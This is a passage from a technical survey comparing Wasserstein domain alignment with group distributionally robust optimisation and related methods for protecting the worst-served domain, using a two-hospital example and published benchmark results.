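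Goyal and Edwards instead choose the weights that minimize the Wasserstein distance between the mixture of source classes and the target. The two domains need not share any classes, because the method then trains a new classifier on a few labeled target examples. But if a class looks different in the two domains, the weights can compensate for that difference as well as for differences in class frequency.

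Another remedy, class-conditional alignment, compares the domains one class at a time. If each class has the same distribution of z in both domains, the classifier has the same error on each class in both. Each domain's error is then the average of these class errors, weighted by the domain's class frequencies. Whatever those frequencies are, the average can't exceed the error on the worst class. If that error is 5%, every domain is at least 95% accurate.

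A constant representation also satisfies the condition, but it makes the classifier give every example the same answer, which is wrong for all classes but one. Measuring the error on the worst class would therefore reveal this collapse.

Imperfect alignment weakens the guarantee considerably. Tachet des Combes and colleagues bound the difference between two domains' errors by

(sum of differences in class share) · (worst class error on the source) + 2(k − 1) · (largest difference in a confusion rate),

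where k is the number of classes and a confusion rate is the share of one class that the classifier mistakes for a particular other class. With ten classes, a difference of one percentage point in a single confusion rate adds 18 points to the bound.

Unbalanced transport replaces the requirement to move all the mass with a penalty for departing from the original amounts, so the plan can leave some mass unmatched. In the example with classes 4 apart, an ordinary plan for the representations moves 40% of the mass from healthy to tumour, which adds 1.6 to the objective. If the penalty is 1 per unit of unmatched mass at each end, leaving that 40% unmatched adds only 0.8, and those slides no longer pull the two classes together.

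*Bi-level Unbalanced Optimal Transport for Partial Domain Adaptation* (Chen, Ren and Yan, 2025) uses such plans when the source has classes that the target lacks. Its method computes one plan between images and another between classes, and each helps determine the other. The class plan identifies source classes with no counterpart in the target, and the method gives them less weight. Chen and colleagues describe the results on standard benchmarks as competitive, but the task is again to do well on the target.

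The penalty is hard to set when the goal is domain invariance. A very large penalty restores ordinary transport, while a very small one leaves almost everything unmatched. With a penalty in between, the plan drops the images that are hardest to match, which may include the unusual slides from the worst-served hospital that most need alignment.

### Equal errors at a lower level

For numerical predictions, Chi and colleagues proved a lower bound on the sum of two groups' mean squared errors:

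error_A + error_B ≥ ½ · [W(labels) − W(predictions)]²,

where the bracket counts as zero if it is negative. W(labels) is the Wasserstein distance between the groups' label distributions, and W(predictions) the distance between their distributions of predictions. Treating the hospitals' labels as the numbers 0 and 1 and giving both the same distribution of predictions makes the sum at least 0.08, so one error is at least 0.04.

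Zhao gives a stronger bound when the distributions of predictions match exactly. The square roots of the two errors then add up to at least the 2-Wasserstein distance between the label distributions. For the hospitals this distance is √0.4 ≈ 0.63, so at least one of the errors must be 0.1 or more. A predictor can achieve an error of 0.1 at both hospitals. It outputs 0.5 for 40% of the slides at each hospital, all healthy slides at A and all tumours at B, and the correct label for the rest.

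Chi and colleagues also plot the possible pairs of errors, with group A's error on one axis and group B's on the other. Their upper bound on the gap confines the pairs to a strip around the diagonal, where the errors are equal. Their lower bound on the sum cuts off the bottom of the strip.

Suppose the two groups' errors can differ by at most 0.06 and must sum to at least 0.08. At each bottom corner of the strip, one group then has an error of 0.01 and the other has 0.07. If group A supplies most of the data, the bounds allow the lowest average error at the corner where A has 0.01 and B has 0.07. Chi and colleagues call the region feasible, but the bounds only rule out pairs outside it. Some pairs inside it may not be achievable by any predictor, and the bounds also depend on the predictor's outputs.

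Aligning the groups can narrow the strip, but the strip has no upper end. A predictor with an error of 0.30 on both groups lies on the diagonal and has no gap. This is how levelling down happens: the gap closes because the better-served domain gets worse, without any benefit to the other. The following figures illustrate it for a classifier:

| Outcome | Accuracy at A | Accuracy at B | Gap | Minimum accuracy |
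|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before alignment | 98% | 90% | 8 points | 90% |
| Levelling down | 90% | 90% | 0 | 90% |
| Loss at both hospitals | 85% | 85% | 0 | 85% |
| Improvement at B | 96% | 93% | 3 points | 93% |

If we judge the three changes by the gap alone, the only one that helps Hospital B ranks last. It is also easy to narrow the gap by making Hospital A worse. Reversing a random 8.3% of the answers there would lower its accuracy from 98% to 90%.

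*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that this is often the predictable result of how developers choose fair classifiers. Most definitions of group fairness require some rate to be equal across groups but don't specify its level. Developers then choose the most accurate model that meets the requirement, and lowering the rate for the better-served group is often the way to meet it that loses the least accuracy. The paper names two broad exceptions, one where model selection fails and one where the model is not expressive enough to treat the groups differently.

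The exception for inexpressive models is unlikely to cover many image networks, whose representations often reveal an image's domain. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022) describes the problem in fair deep classifiers as Pareto inefficiency, meaning that some group could do better without any other group doing worse.

A small gap or distance is therefore a poor criterion for choosing how heavily to weight alignment, as the tissue-slide experiment of Falahkheirkhah and colleagues also showed. Measuring accuracy on new images from each training domain would reveal levelling down directly.

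### Identical inputs with opposite labels

Matching can also make labels conflict even when the classes are equally common. In an example by Zhao and colleagues, the input x is a single number. The source is spread evenly from −1 to 0 and has label 1 above −0.5. The target is spread evenly from 1 to 2 and has label 1 below 1.5. A classifier that assigns label 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 is correct on both domains.

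Suppose the feature extractor adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both domains now cover the interval from 0 to 1 evenly, but label 1 belongs to the upper half of the source and the lower half of the target. Any label the classifier gives a point in that interval is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so the two error rates always add up to 100%.

Reversing the target after the shift would match the labels as well. With labels again 1 apart, the distances are:

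| Representation | Marginal distance | Joint distance | Lowest possible sum of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 2 | 2 | 0% |
| Both domains shifted | 0 | 0.5 | 100% |
| Both shifted, target reversed | 0 | 0 | 0% |

As in the earlier example with ones and sevens, only the joint distance detects the conflict. But that distance also falls from 2 to 0.5 in the step that makes a good shared classifier impossible.

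In that example, the feature extractor can reverse the target because the two domains contain different inputs. If the inputs are identical, it can't treat the domains differently. In the simplest case Zhao describes, two groups have the same inputs, but everyone in one group has the label 0 and everyone in the other has the label 1. Any shared predictor's mean absolute errors on the two groups then add up to at least 1.

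Real conflicts are more likely to affect some inputs than all of them. If two hospitals see the same mix of slides but their pathologists follow different rules and label 10% of the slides differently, a shared classifier must have an error rate of at least 5% at one or both hospitals. More data or better alignment can't lower that minimum.

A joint critic would detect such a disagreement, but training against that critic might hide it. Suppose two equally common tissue types lie a distance s apart, and the hospitals label them in opposite ways. The joint distance is the smaller of s and 1. Training can reduce it to zero only by merging the two types, and the classifier then cannot tell them apart.

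The solution has to come from outside the representation. Zhao points out that, in the simplest case, a predictor can be perfect if it also receives the group. The hospitals could likewise share a feature extractor but use separate final classifiers, or they could agree on a common labelling rule. With separate classifiers, the bound on the risk gap no longer applies, because it assumes that both domains use the same f.

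### Too much alignment

Even without label shift or conflicting labels, strong alignment can remove information that a classifier needs. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* reports a test of this on PACS. The researchers trained on three of its four domains, varied the weight of a loss that aligns each class across them, and measured accuracy on the fourth. They also trained a probe to guess an image's domain from its representation, taking its class into account:

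| Weight of alignment | Remaining discrepancy | Accuracy of the probe | Accuracy on the held-out domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0548 | 93.4% | 89.2% |
| 0.001 | 0.0262 | 92.5% | 89.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.0251 | 89.5% | 91.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.0219 | 80.1% | 89.2% |
| 1 | 0.0211 | 75.5% | 84.1% |
| 10 | 0.0011 | 34.6% | 16.1% |

The discrepancy fell at every step, but accuracy peaked at a weight of 0.01. At the heaviest weight, both the probe and the classifier scored close to chance (33% for three domains and 14% for seven classes), so the representation had evidently lost nearly all information about the image.

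The discrepancy was a poor guide to accuracy. It halved between the first two weights while accuracy stayed the same, and it hardly changed between 0.1 and 1 while accuracy fell by 5 points. These accuracies are for an unseen domain, so they don't show which weight would be best for the three training domains.

In *On Learning Domain-Invariant Representations for Transfer Learning with Multiple Sources*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues increased the strength of alignment on coloured MNIST digits. Accuracy rose at first and then fell, both on validation images from the source domains and on the target. Too much alignment can therefore also harm the domains that a classifier trains on, although an average over them doesn't show what happened to the worst one.

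*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) explains why the harm may be unequal. Penalizing the difference between domains leaves fewer classifiers to choose from, so predictions get worse. The representation that remains may also suit one domain better than another.

### Aligning only some of the domains

MESSI, the method proposed in the mixture-of-experts study, is meant to align only domains that share useful features. It has six small networks, called experts, and a router that sets how much each expert contributes based on the image. An expert aligns a class across two domains mainly when the router sends it images of that class from both.

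The theory behind MESSI includes an example with four domains and two features, each either −1 or 1. In two of the domains, the label equals feature 1 and feature 2 is noise, while in the other two, the label equals feature 2 and feature 1 is noise. The researchers argue that a representation invariant across all four domains must discard useful information, while separate representations for the two pairs need not.

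However, identical inputs again have opposite labels here. If the noise is evenly balanced, all four combinations of features are equally common in every domain, so a router that receives only the image can't determine which pair of domains it came from. A shared classifier can guarantee at most 75% accuracy on every domain, because the two features agree on half the images and it has to guess on the other half. The sum of the two features is enough to reach that accuracy, and it is invariant across all four domains. Aligning subsets can help only if the image shows which subset it belongs to.

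In experiments on PACS, the researchers compared several versions of the same network. The accuracies are averages over the four held-out domains:

| Alignment | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 89.1% |
| All classes and pairs of domains | 87.1% |
| Random subsets | 87.0% |
| Subsets chosen by the router, without the two routing losses | 89.0% |
| Full MESSI | 90.9% |

Aligning everything gave lower accuracy than using no alignment. Choosing subsets to align avoided that drop in accuracy but produced no gain until the researchers added two training losses that make the router's assignments decisive and spread the work among the experts. Removing alignment from the full method lowered accuracy to 86.9%, so the gain seems to come from the combination. MESSI with optimal transport took about six times as long to train as an earlier mixture-of-experts method.

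MESSI's advantage was larger when there were many domains. In a test on rotated and coloured digits, the researchers increased the number of training domains from 3 to 17 without increasing the total number of images. About a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, which limits accuracy to roughly 75%. On a held-out domain, MESSI peaked at 75.3% and ended at 73.5%. A method that matches the averages and correlations of features across all domains peaked at 72.0% and ended at 69.4% with the lightest matching weight. With the heaviest, it fell from 67.7% to 59.8%.

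The evidence most closely related to domain invariance comes from wildlife cameras. On new images from the 243 training cameras, MESSI had a macro F1 score of 51.1, compared with 47.3 for each of two other mixtures of experts. Macro F1 accounts for both missed animals and false identifications, and it gives equal weight to every species but not to every camera. The researchers don't report results for individual cameras, so it's unclear whether results improved for the worst-served camera.

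## Methods that target the worst domain directly

Alignment tries to lower the highest risk indirectly, by making the domains look alike. If every domain has labels, we can instead estimate each domain's risk and train on whichever is highest. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) does this. It minimises

max over d of R_d(θ),

where θ stands for all the adjustable numbers in the network. Papers on the method speak of groups rather than domains, because a group can also be a combination of a label and some other feature, such as waterbirds photographed on land.

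### Raising the weight of the worst group

The standard version for neural networks comes from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They write the objective as

minimise over θ, maximise over q: q₁R₁ + q₂R₂ + … + qₙRₙ,

where the weights q are non-negative and add up to 1. This has the same value as before, because the weighted sum is largest when all the weight is on the group with the highest risk. Each training step then works as follows:

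1. Draw examples from one group and compute their loss ℓ.
2. Multiply that group's weight by e^(ηℓ), where η is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Update the network by gradient descent on the loss times the group's weight.

An earlier algorithm picked the group with the highest average loss at every step, but Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Keeping the group weights adds less than 5% to the running time.

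We try this on the two hospitals with losses θ² and (θ − 1)². We start at θ = 0.1, where training on average loss settled, and give the hospitals equal weights. We set η to 1 and the network's learning rate to 0.1, and for simplicity use both hospitals in every step. In the first update, the weights grow by factors of e^0.01 = 1.01 and e^0.81 = 2.25, and dividing by their sum gives new weights of 0.31 and 0.69. The weighted loss has a slope of −1.18 at θ = 0.1, so θ rises by 0.118.

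| Update | θ before | Loss, large hospital | Loss, small hospital | New weights | θ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.810 | 0.31 and 0.69 | 0.218 |
| Second | 0.218 | 0.048 | 0.612 | 0.20 and 0.80 | 0.334 |

θ passes 0.5 on the fourth update, rises to about 0.68, and then settles back at 0.5, the minimax choice, with equal weights. With the losses θ² and 4(θ − 1)², the same procedure settles at weights of two thirds and one third, the correct weights for that pair.

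If the losses are convex (bowl-shaped) in θ, the minimax solution also minimises the weighted loss for some fixed set of weights. Neural network losses aren't convex, and Sagawa and colleagues give an example with two data points where no such weights exist. The lowest possible worst-case loss in that example is 0.6, but minimising any weighted average leads to a worst-case loss of 1.

### Networks that fit every group perfectly

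Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three datasets where a misleading feature usually goes with the label. For Waterbirds, they pasted birds onto backgrounds so that most waterbirds appear over water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the task is to recognise blond hair, and only 1,387 of 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction. These were the accuracies on the worst group of the test set:

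| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, usual settings | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO, usual settings | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Average loss, strong weight penalty | 21.3% | 37.8% | – |
| Group DRO, strong weight penalty | 84.6% | 86.7% | – |
| Average loss, stopped early | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

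Under the usual settings, both methods reached at least 99% training accuracy on every group. A network that fits every example has almost no loss on any group, so it is close to optimal for both objectives, and reweighting the groups has little effect. The errors on rare groups appear only on new images. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that group DRO does not help in this case, although they report a gain of 17 points on Waterbirds.

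Group DRO worked only with strong regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its training data perfectly. This meant either making the penalty on large weights 1,000 to 10,000 times its usual strength or stopping training after a few passes through the data. Networks trained on average loss did worse on the rare groups under the same measures, because a network that can't fit every example tends to misfit those that contribute least to the average. With early stopping, group DRO lowered average accuracy by 0.6 to 2.8 points.

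Small groups still lost more accuracy between training and testing. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, accuracy dropped by 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to the loss of a group with n examples, where C is a constant they tuned. At C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss of a group of 56 images and 0.03 to that of a group of 5,600. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

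Each group here contains a single label, as in the toxic-comment benchmark, so large gains on the worst group don't imply equally large gains in accuracy on the worst domain.

### Minimax fairness

In *Minimax Group Fairness*, Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020) minimise the highest error over groups of people. They describe training as a game in which a regulator raises the weights of groups with high errors and a learner responds with the best model for the current weights. The final classifier is a random choice among the models from all rounds. With K groups and losses between 0 and 1, ln K / (2ε²) rounds are enough to come within ε of the lowest possible maximum error. For five hospitals and ε = 0.05, that is 322 rounds, and each requires training a complete model. Group DRO is more practical for large networks because it takes only one gradient step per round.

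The guarantee also assumes that the learner finds the best model every time. No efficient algorithm does this when the goal is to minimize the number of classification errors, so Diana and colleagues use approximations in that case. The difference between training and test error depends mainly on the size of the smallest group.

A minimax model is at least as accurate for every group as any model of the same kind that makes the groups' errors equal. If the equal error is 10%, the lowest possible maximum error is at most 10%, so no group's error under the minimax model exceeds 10%. Minimax training may still harm better-served groups to help the worst one, but unlike a method that rewards equality, it doesn't reward harming one group when no other group benefits.

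Diana and colleagues also propose a compromise that minimises the average error while keeping every group's error within a chosen limit. In the hospital example with shares of 90% and 10%, the minimax solution has a loss of 0.25 at both hospitals. With a limit of 0.36, the best choice is θ = 0.4. The large hospital's loss is then 0.16, the small one's is 0.36, and the average falls from 0.25 to 0.18.

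### Penalising differences in risk

Risk extrapolation penalises differences between the domains' risks. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, minimise

R₁ + … + Rₘ + β · variance of (R₁, …, Rₘ).

In the gradient of this objective, each domain d has weight 1 + (2β/m) · (R_d − mean risk). With two domains and β = 10, the weight is negative for any domain whose risk is more than 0.1 below the mean. Training then raises that domain's risk, so the method can make domains more equal by doing worse on the better one. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that it may raise the risk on the best domains.

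They accept this because they want to generalise to unseen domains. In one experiment, they coloured MNIST digits red or green so that colour predicted the label well in both training domains but predicted the opposite label in the test domain. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so a network that used only shape could reach at most 75% accuracy.

| Training | Accuracy on the training domains | Accuracy on the test domain |
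|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Group DRO | 88.9% | 22.3% |
| Variance penalty | 71.5% | 68.7% |

Group DRO kept using colour, because colour helped in every domain it trained on. This is the right behaviour for domain invariance, and the variance penalty would give up 17 points of accuracy on the domains that matter. On four standard benchmarks for unseen domains, the penalty did about as well as ordinary training (85.8% against 85.7% on PACS, for example). *Risk Variance Penalization* (Xie, Ye and colleagues, 2020) later changed the penalty slightly to give it a firmer theoretical basis and proposed a way to set its weight.

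Both minimax training and variance penalties have trouble when one domain is inherently harder. Suppose that unreadable slides add 2 to the small hospital's loss whatever the network does, so that its loss is (θ − 1)² + 2:

| Objective | θ | Large hospital | Small hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss (shares of 90% and 10%) | 0.1 | 0.01 | 2.81 |
| Lowest maximum | 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Equal losses (very large β) | 1.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
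| Lowest maximum excess over a hospital's own model | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 |

The small hospital has the higher loss for every θ below 1.5, so minimax training minimises only that hospital's loss. Equalising the losses is worse for both hospitals than the minimax solution. The method in the last row first subtracts from each hospital's loss the loss of a model trained on that hospital alone, which is 0 for the large hospital and 2 for the small one. Compared with equalising, this gives the small hospital the same loss and the large hospital a loss one ninth as large. It requires training the separate models first, but we also need those models to tell a sacrificed domain from a hard one.

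### Reweighting and retraining the last layer

A simpler remedy is to draw equally often from every group, so that the objective becomes the plain average of the group risks. Sagawa and colleagues compared this with the other two objectives, tuning regularisation and stopping time for all three. These are the accuracies on the worst group, with average accuracy in brackets:

| Dataset | Average loss | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
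|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% (97.0%) | 88.0% (95.1%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| CelebA | 47.8% (94.9%) | 83.3% (92.9%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% (82.8%) | 64.8% (81.2%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |

On the two image datasets, equal sampling alone achieved more than 85% of group DRO's gain over ordinary training. On MultiNLI it made the worst group slightly worse, apparently because training favored the rarest group at the expense of others. Equal sampling's objective doesn't include the gap between groups, so it doesn't reward lowering accuracy on the better-served groups to close that gap, but a difficult group can still end up with lower accuracy than the rest.

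Last-layer retraining, also called deep feature reweighting (DFR), applies the same idea to a finished network. It freezes the feature extractor and trains a new final layer on equal numbers of examples from each group, as *Corner Cases* (2025) describes. This takes little compute, but the smallest group limits the size of the balanced set. If there are four groups and the smallest has 56 images, the balanced set can have only 224. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) takes the balanced set from validation data and repeats the retraining 20 times. Since z doesn't change, the method can't restore information that the feature extractor has discarded, and an image's source is as easy to predict from z as before.

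These methods help with only some kinds of shift. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 models with 20 algorithms on 12 datasets and found that the algorithms improved accuracy on subgroups only for certain types of shift. Researchers usually choose among models by their accuracy on the worst group of a validation set, which requires group labels for that set too. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy on the worst class was a surprisingly good substitute.

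### Guarding against every nearby distribution

Wasserstein distributionally robust optimisation has a similar name to group DRO and uses the same distance as alignment, but it does something different. It minimises the highest risk over every distribution Q within a Wasserstein distance ε of the training distribution P. The earlier bound on the risk gap shows what this involves, since for every such Q

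R(Q) ≤ R(P) + κ√(λ² + 1) · ε.

Alignment is meant to reduce the distance between two particular domains. Wasserstein DRO keeps ε fixed and favours classifiers whose loss changes little when the data move. It needs labelled examples but no record of which domain they come from, and it doesn't make the domains' representations alike.

The set of nearby distributions describes known domains poorly. In the two-point example, P has half its mass at (z, y) = (0, 0) and half at (4, 1), and Q, with points at (1, 0) and (3, 1), is a distance of 1 away. Reversing every label in P also gives a distribution a distance of 1 away. Any classifier's absolute losses on P and on the reversed version add up to at least 1, so its highest risk over all distributions within a distance of 1 is at least 0.5. But a classifier that rises from 0 at z = 1 to 1 at z = 3 has no loss on either P or Q. Sagawa and colleagues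 object more generally that a large set of this kind leads to overly pessimistic models.

Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) combine the two kinds of DRO in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*. They move each representation a short distance in the direction that increases its loss, then apply group DRO to the moved representations. The limit on this distance is proportional to 1/√n for a group of n examples. Labels can't change, which rules out reversed distributions like the one above.

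In their experiments, plain group DRO's accuracy on the worst group fell from 89.3% on the original CelebA dataset to 59.8% when the blond men in the training images wore no glasses and those in the test images all did. The combined method's accuracy fell less, from 90.4% to 72.1%. A few dozen or a few hundred examples may not represent a domain well, and minimising the highest training risk can't correct for that.

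### Comparison with Wasserstein alignment

| Method | What training lowers | Labels needed | Can it level down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO and minimax fairness | Highest risk | In every domain | Its objective doesn't reward it |
| Variance penalty | Total risk and differences in risk | In every domain | Yes |
| Equal sampling, last-layer retraining | Mean of the domain risks | In every domain | Its objective doesn't reward it |
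| Wasserstein DRO | Highest risk near the training data | Yes, but not which domain | It doesn't compare domains |
| Joint Wasserstein alignment | Joint distance and classification losses | Some in every domain | Yes |

Alignment can learn from unlabelled images, which cannot be used to measure a domain's risk. It is also the only one of these approaches designed to hide which domain an image came from. Minimax training directly targets the risk on the worst-served domain, so it doesn't rely on a smaller distance between domains leading to a lower risk. Its main practical difficulty with scarce labels is the one Sagawa and colleagues found. A large network can memorise 1,000 labelled digits from each domain, and the group weights then carry little information unless strong regularisation prevents this.

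The methods can be combined by keeping the critic and replacing the fixed weights on the classification losses with weights that shift toward the domain with the highest risk. Andéol and colleagues did a version of this by hand in their final pass, when they gave SVHN three times the weight of MNIST.

No published study seems to compare joint Wasserstein alignment with group DRO by minimum accuracy over the training domains. Andéol and colleagues cite group DRO but did not test it, although every domain in their experiments had some labeled images on which they could have run it.

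The closest comparison is by Chi and colleagues, in which alignment did better on four of five datasets than bounded group loss, a method much like the compromise of Diana and colleagues. However, they judged the methods by the gap and the overall fit, not by the error of the worse-served group, and some of the limits they tried were too loose to matter. On the two yes-or-no datasets, the limits were 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. If these limits apply to the squared error, a predictor that always answers 0.5 meets the limits of 0.3 and 0.5, because its error is 0.25 on both groups.

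Other comparisons use different forms of alignment. Koh and colleagues compared group DRO with CORAL, which matches the averages and correlations of features across domains. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) also treats domains as groups and includes CORAL, risk extrapolation and a method that uses a domain discriminator. On the tissue slides, Falahkheirkhah and colleagues' transport loss beat the published group DRO figures, but with a different network and on hospitals that had supplied no labels.

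In *Moment Alignment*, Chen, Si and colleagues (2025) match the first and second derivatives of the loss across domains, which they show is closely related to matching the averages and correlations of features. They trained only a final classifier on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, and report better accuracy on the worst group. This is some evidence that alignment can help the worst-served part of the data, but their method doesn't use the Wasserstein distance or unlabelled examples.

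### Large pretrained models

Better pretraining has not removed the need for these methods on the standard benchmarks. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) reports results for a linear classifier trained on average loss, using representations from CLIP ViT-L/14, a large model pretrained on images and captions. The classifier's average accuracy was 97.6% on Waterbirds and 94.7% on CelebA, but its worst-group accuracy was 65.9% and 28.3%. CLIP without further training, using only written descriptions of the groups, had a worst-group accuracy of 25.4% on Waterbirds and 66.9% on CelebA. So on CelebA, the trained classifier had less than half the worst-group accuracy of CLIP alone.

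In November 2026, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, compared several training methods on frozen representations from four pretrained networks. Across both datasets, ordinary training had an accuracy of 20% to 84% on the worst group, and the robust methods averaged 63% to 95%. For one of the networks, ResNet-50, they report:

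| Training of the final layer | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 51.0% | 41.6% |
| Group DRO | 65.4% | 75.7% |
| Equal numbers from each group | 63.2% | 75.3% |
| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | 81.2% | 85.1% |

Group DRO was hardly better than simple balancing here, and DFR, which also uses balanced data, did much better than both. The ranking varies across studies. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that group DRO generally corrected models better than DFR on small training sets of about 800 images, though it sometimes lowered accuracy on the majority groups. Two other correction methods usually achieved larger gains than either.

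*STaR-DRO* (2026) reports that group DRO lowered the loss of the language model Llama-3.3-70B compared with ordinary fine-tuning. A version with more selective weights lowered the average loss per group by another 34%. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies group DRO to reasoning problems, grouped by difficulty.

This work suggests that methods aimed at the worst group can still beat ordinary training on strong pretrained models. The evidence comes mostly from groups defined by a misleading feature, and much of it from networks with a frozen feature extractor. We can infer little from it about a fully trained model that serves several hospitals, each with plenty of labels. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) also proves that if the list of groups is incomplete, group DRO can leave a group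 worse off than ordinary training would. In the hospital example, if an unlisted hospital resembles the large one, moving θ from 0.1 to 0.5 would raise its loss from 0.01 to 0.25.

Octadion and colleagues also tested a remedy that leaves the model unchanged. A conformal predictor returns a set of possible labels, using a threshold chosen so that the set contains the right one at a stated rate, here 90%. With a single threshold for all groups, the sets in one setting contained the right label for 89% of all images but only 51% of images of waterbirds on land. A separate threshold for each group closed most gaps of this kind, whatever the training method. The choice of training method changed the rate for the worst group by up to 36 points under a single threshold, but by at most 2.4 points under separate thresholds.

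Separate thresholds make the model's uncertainty estimates more reliable, but they don't make its answers more accurate. With only two classes, a set that contains both labels is always right but gives the user no information. Robust training tended to give the worst group smaller sets, so it was still useful after the thresholds had been corrected. Separate thresholds also require labelled examples from every group and, for each new image, knowledge of the background or other feature that defines its group. A hospital would usually know which slides are its own, but a representation built to hide a slide's source could not be used to identify it.
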